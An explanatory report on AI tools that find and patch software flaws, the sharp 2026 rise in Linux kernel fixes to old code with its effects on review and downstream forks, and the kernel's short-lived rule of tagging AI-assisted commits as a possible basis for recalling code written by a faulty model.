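AI agents can now do much of the work of finding old flaws and writing patches. Some, such as BugStone-E2E, start from a known flaw and look for variants of it. Google has built Big Sleep, which searches for unknown vulnerabilities, and CodeMender, which writes patches. Teams in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, built systems that do both.

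The Linux kernel's public history shows what can happen to a large project when many people start using AI for this. Beale (2026) used Claude models to analyse that history in *Security Fix Dynamics*. Kernel developers fixed about 3,000 flaws with CVEs a year in 2024 and 2025, then 8,283 in the first eleven months of 2026. The median age of the fixed flaws rose from a little over three years to 4.9 years, and a quarter of them had been there for more than ten years.

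The increase was especially large for fixes to code more than six months old, whether or not they concerned security:

| Fixes to older code | October–December 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 2,395 | 8,183 |
| Declared AI help | 6 | 2,457 |
| Written by first-time contributors | 258 | 3,149 |

Part of the growth reflects better record-keeping. After allowing for that, Beale estimates that developers were fixing older code at about three times the usual rate. AI probably explains much of this, but it's unclear from the records exactly how much, because many contributors did not declare their use of it. The extra fixes don't seem to be trivial, since the share that received a CVE rose from 22% in an average quarter of the previous year to 38%. But the kernel project assigns a CVE to any fix with a plausible effect on security, so this rise doesn't show how many of the flaws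 an attacker could have used.

So far the kernel's maintainers have mostly kept up, but they test a smaller share of the fixes:

| Fixes to older code | April–September 2025 | April–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fixes | 4,498 | 13,562 |
| Number of reviewers | 785 | 1,188 |
| Fixes with a recorded review | 54% | 49% |
| Fixes with a recorded test | 11.8% | 6.9% |

The median time from writing a fix to merging it rose only slightly, from 4.8 to 5.2 days. Posch (2026) reported in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that the project has also started using AI for reviews. New fixes needed fewer quick corrections than before. That could mean the fixes were better, or that people were too busy with old code to find the mistakes in new code.

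Beale also estimates how much work a lasting threefold rate would create. Before 2026, 63% of fixes to ordinary code concerned code more than six months old. If that part triples and the rest stays the same, the number of newly found bugs rises to

0.37 + 0.63 × 3 = 2.26 times its old level.

Fixes sometimes need fixing too. If each fix leads to an average of R further ones, each bug needs 1 / (1 − R) fixes in total. Over five years, R would rise from 0.09 to 0.17, because people would also find more of the mistakes in earlier fixes. The total workload would then be

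2.26 × (1 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.17) ≈ 2.5 times its old level.

This assumes that the supply of undiscovered bugs doesn't start to run out.

Faster repair upstream can leave copies worse off. Every kernel fix is another change that phone makers and other owners of modified kernels have to apply, and publishing it also shows attackers where the flaw is. In the Korea University study, the kernel had more patches that did not fit a copy than any other project. Even before the increase in 2026, several maintainers of outdated forks told Lefeuvre and colleagues that they lacked the people to keep up. AI agents could help them adapt and test the patches, but someone has to run the agents on each fork.

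### Could a record of the model allow a recall?

In principle, a record of which model wrote which code would let owners find the code a faulty model wrote. Suppose the commit that added the ticket machine's passenger-name function had listed model A as the author. When a researcher reported that model A often omits length checks, the owner could have listed everything model A wrote and had model B review it. The record would give the owner a reason to look and much less code to check, though it would not show which functions were flawed.

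The Linux kernel briefly kept such a record. From January 2026 its guidelines asked contributors to add a line in this form to AI-assisted changes:

```text
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION
```

In July, Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, proposed replacing the model's name with "LLM", arguing that naming it gave companies free advertising and added little useful information. But a recall depends on the name and version, since "LLM" can't distinguish model A from model B. In the discussion, Jonathan Corbet, the kernel's documentation maintainer, noted that at least one maintainer already removed the lines before accepting changes.

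The project stopped requiring the AI attribution line in October. According to Beale, only about 10% of the commits in that development cycle had the line, although many more contributors were using AI. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, had objected in the email thread *Remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026) that reviewers used the line to know when to examine a change as AI-written. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, complains that it will now be hard to tell whether AI-written code introduced a serious defect. Maintainers still want contributors to explain how they made a change, but in the message that accompanies it rather than in the kernel's permanent history.

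No AI company or software project appears to have carried out a recall of this kind. The closest effort, Georgia Tech's tracker, works in the opposite direction, from a fixed flaw back to an AI tool. The signatures some tools leave in commits could support only a partial recall, because much AI-written code probably lacks them. A company that runs an assistant on its own servers might have a more complete record in its logs, if it keeps them. It could then warn customers who had received a particular flaw, but each would still have to check whether the code was in use and fix it.
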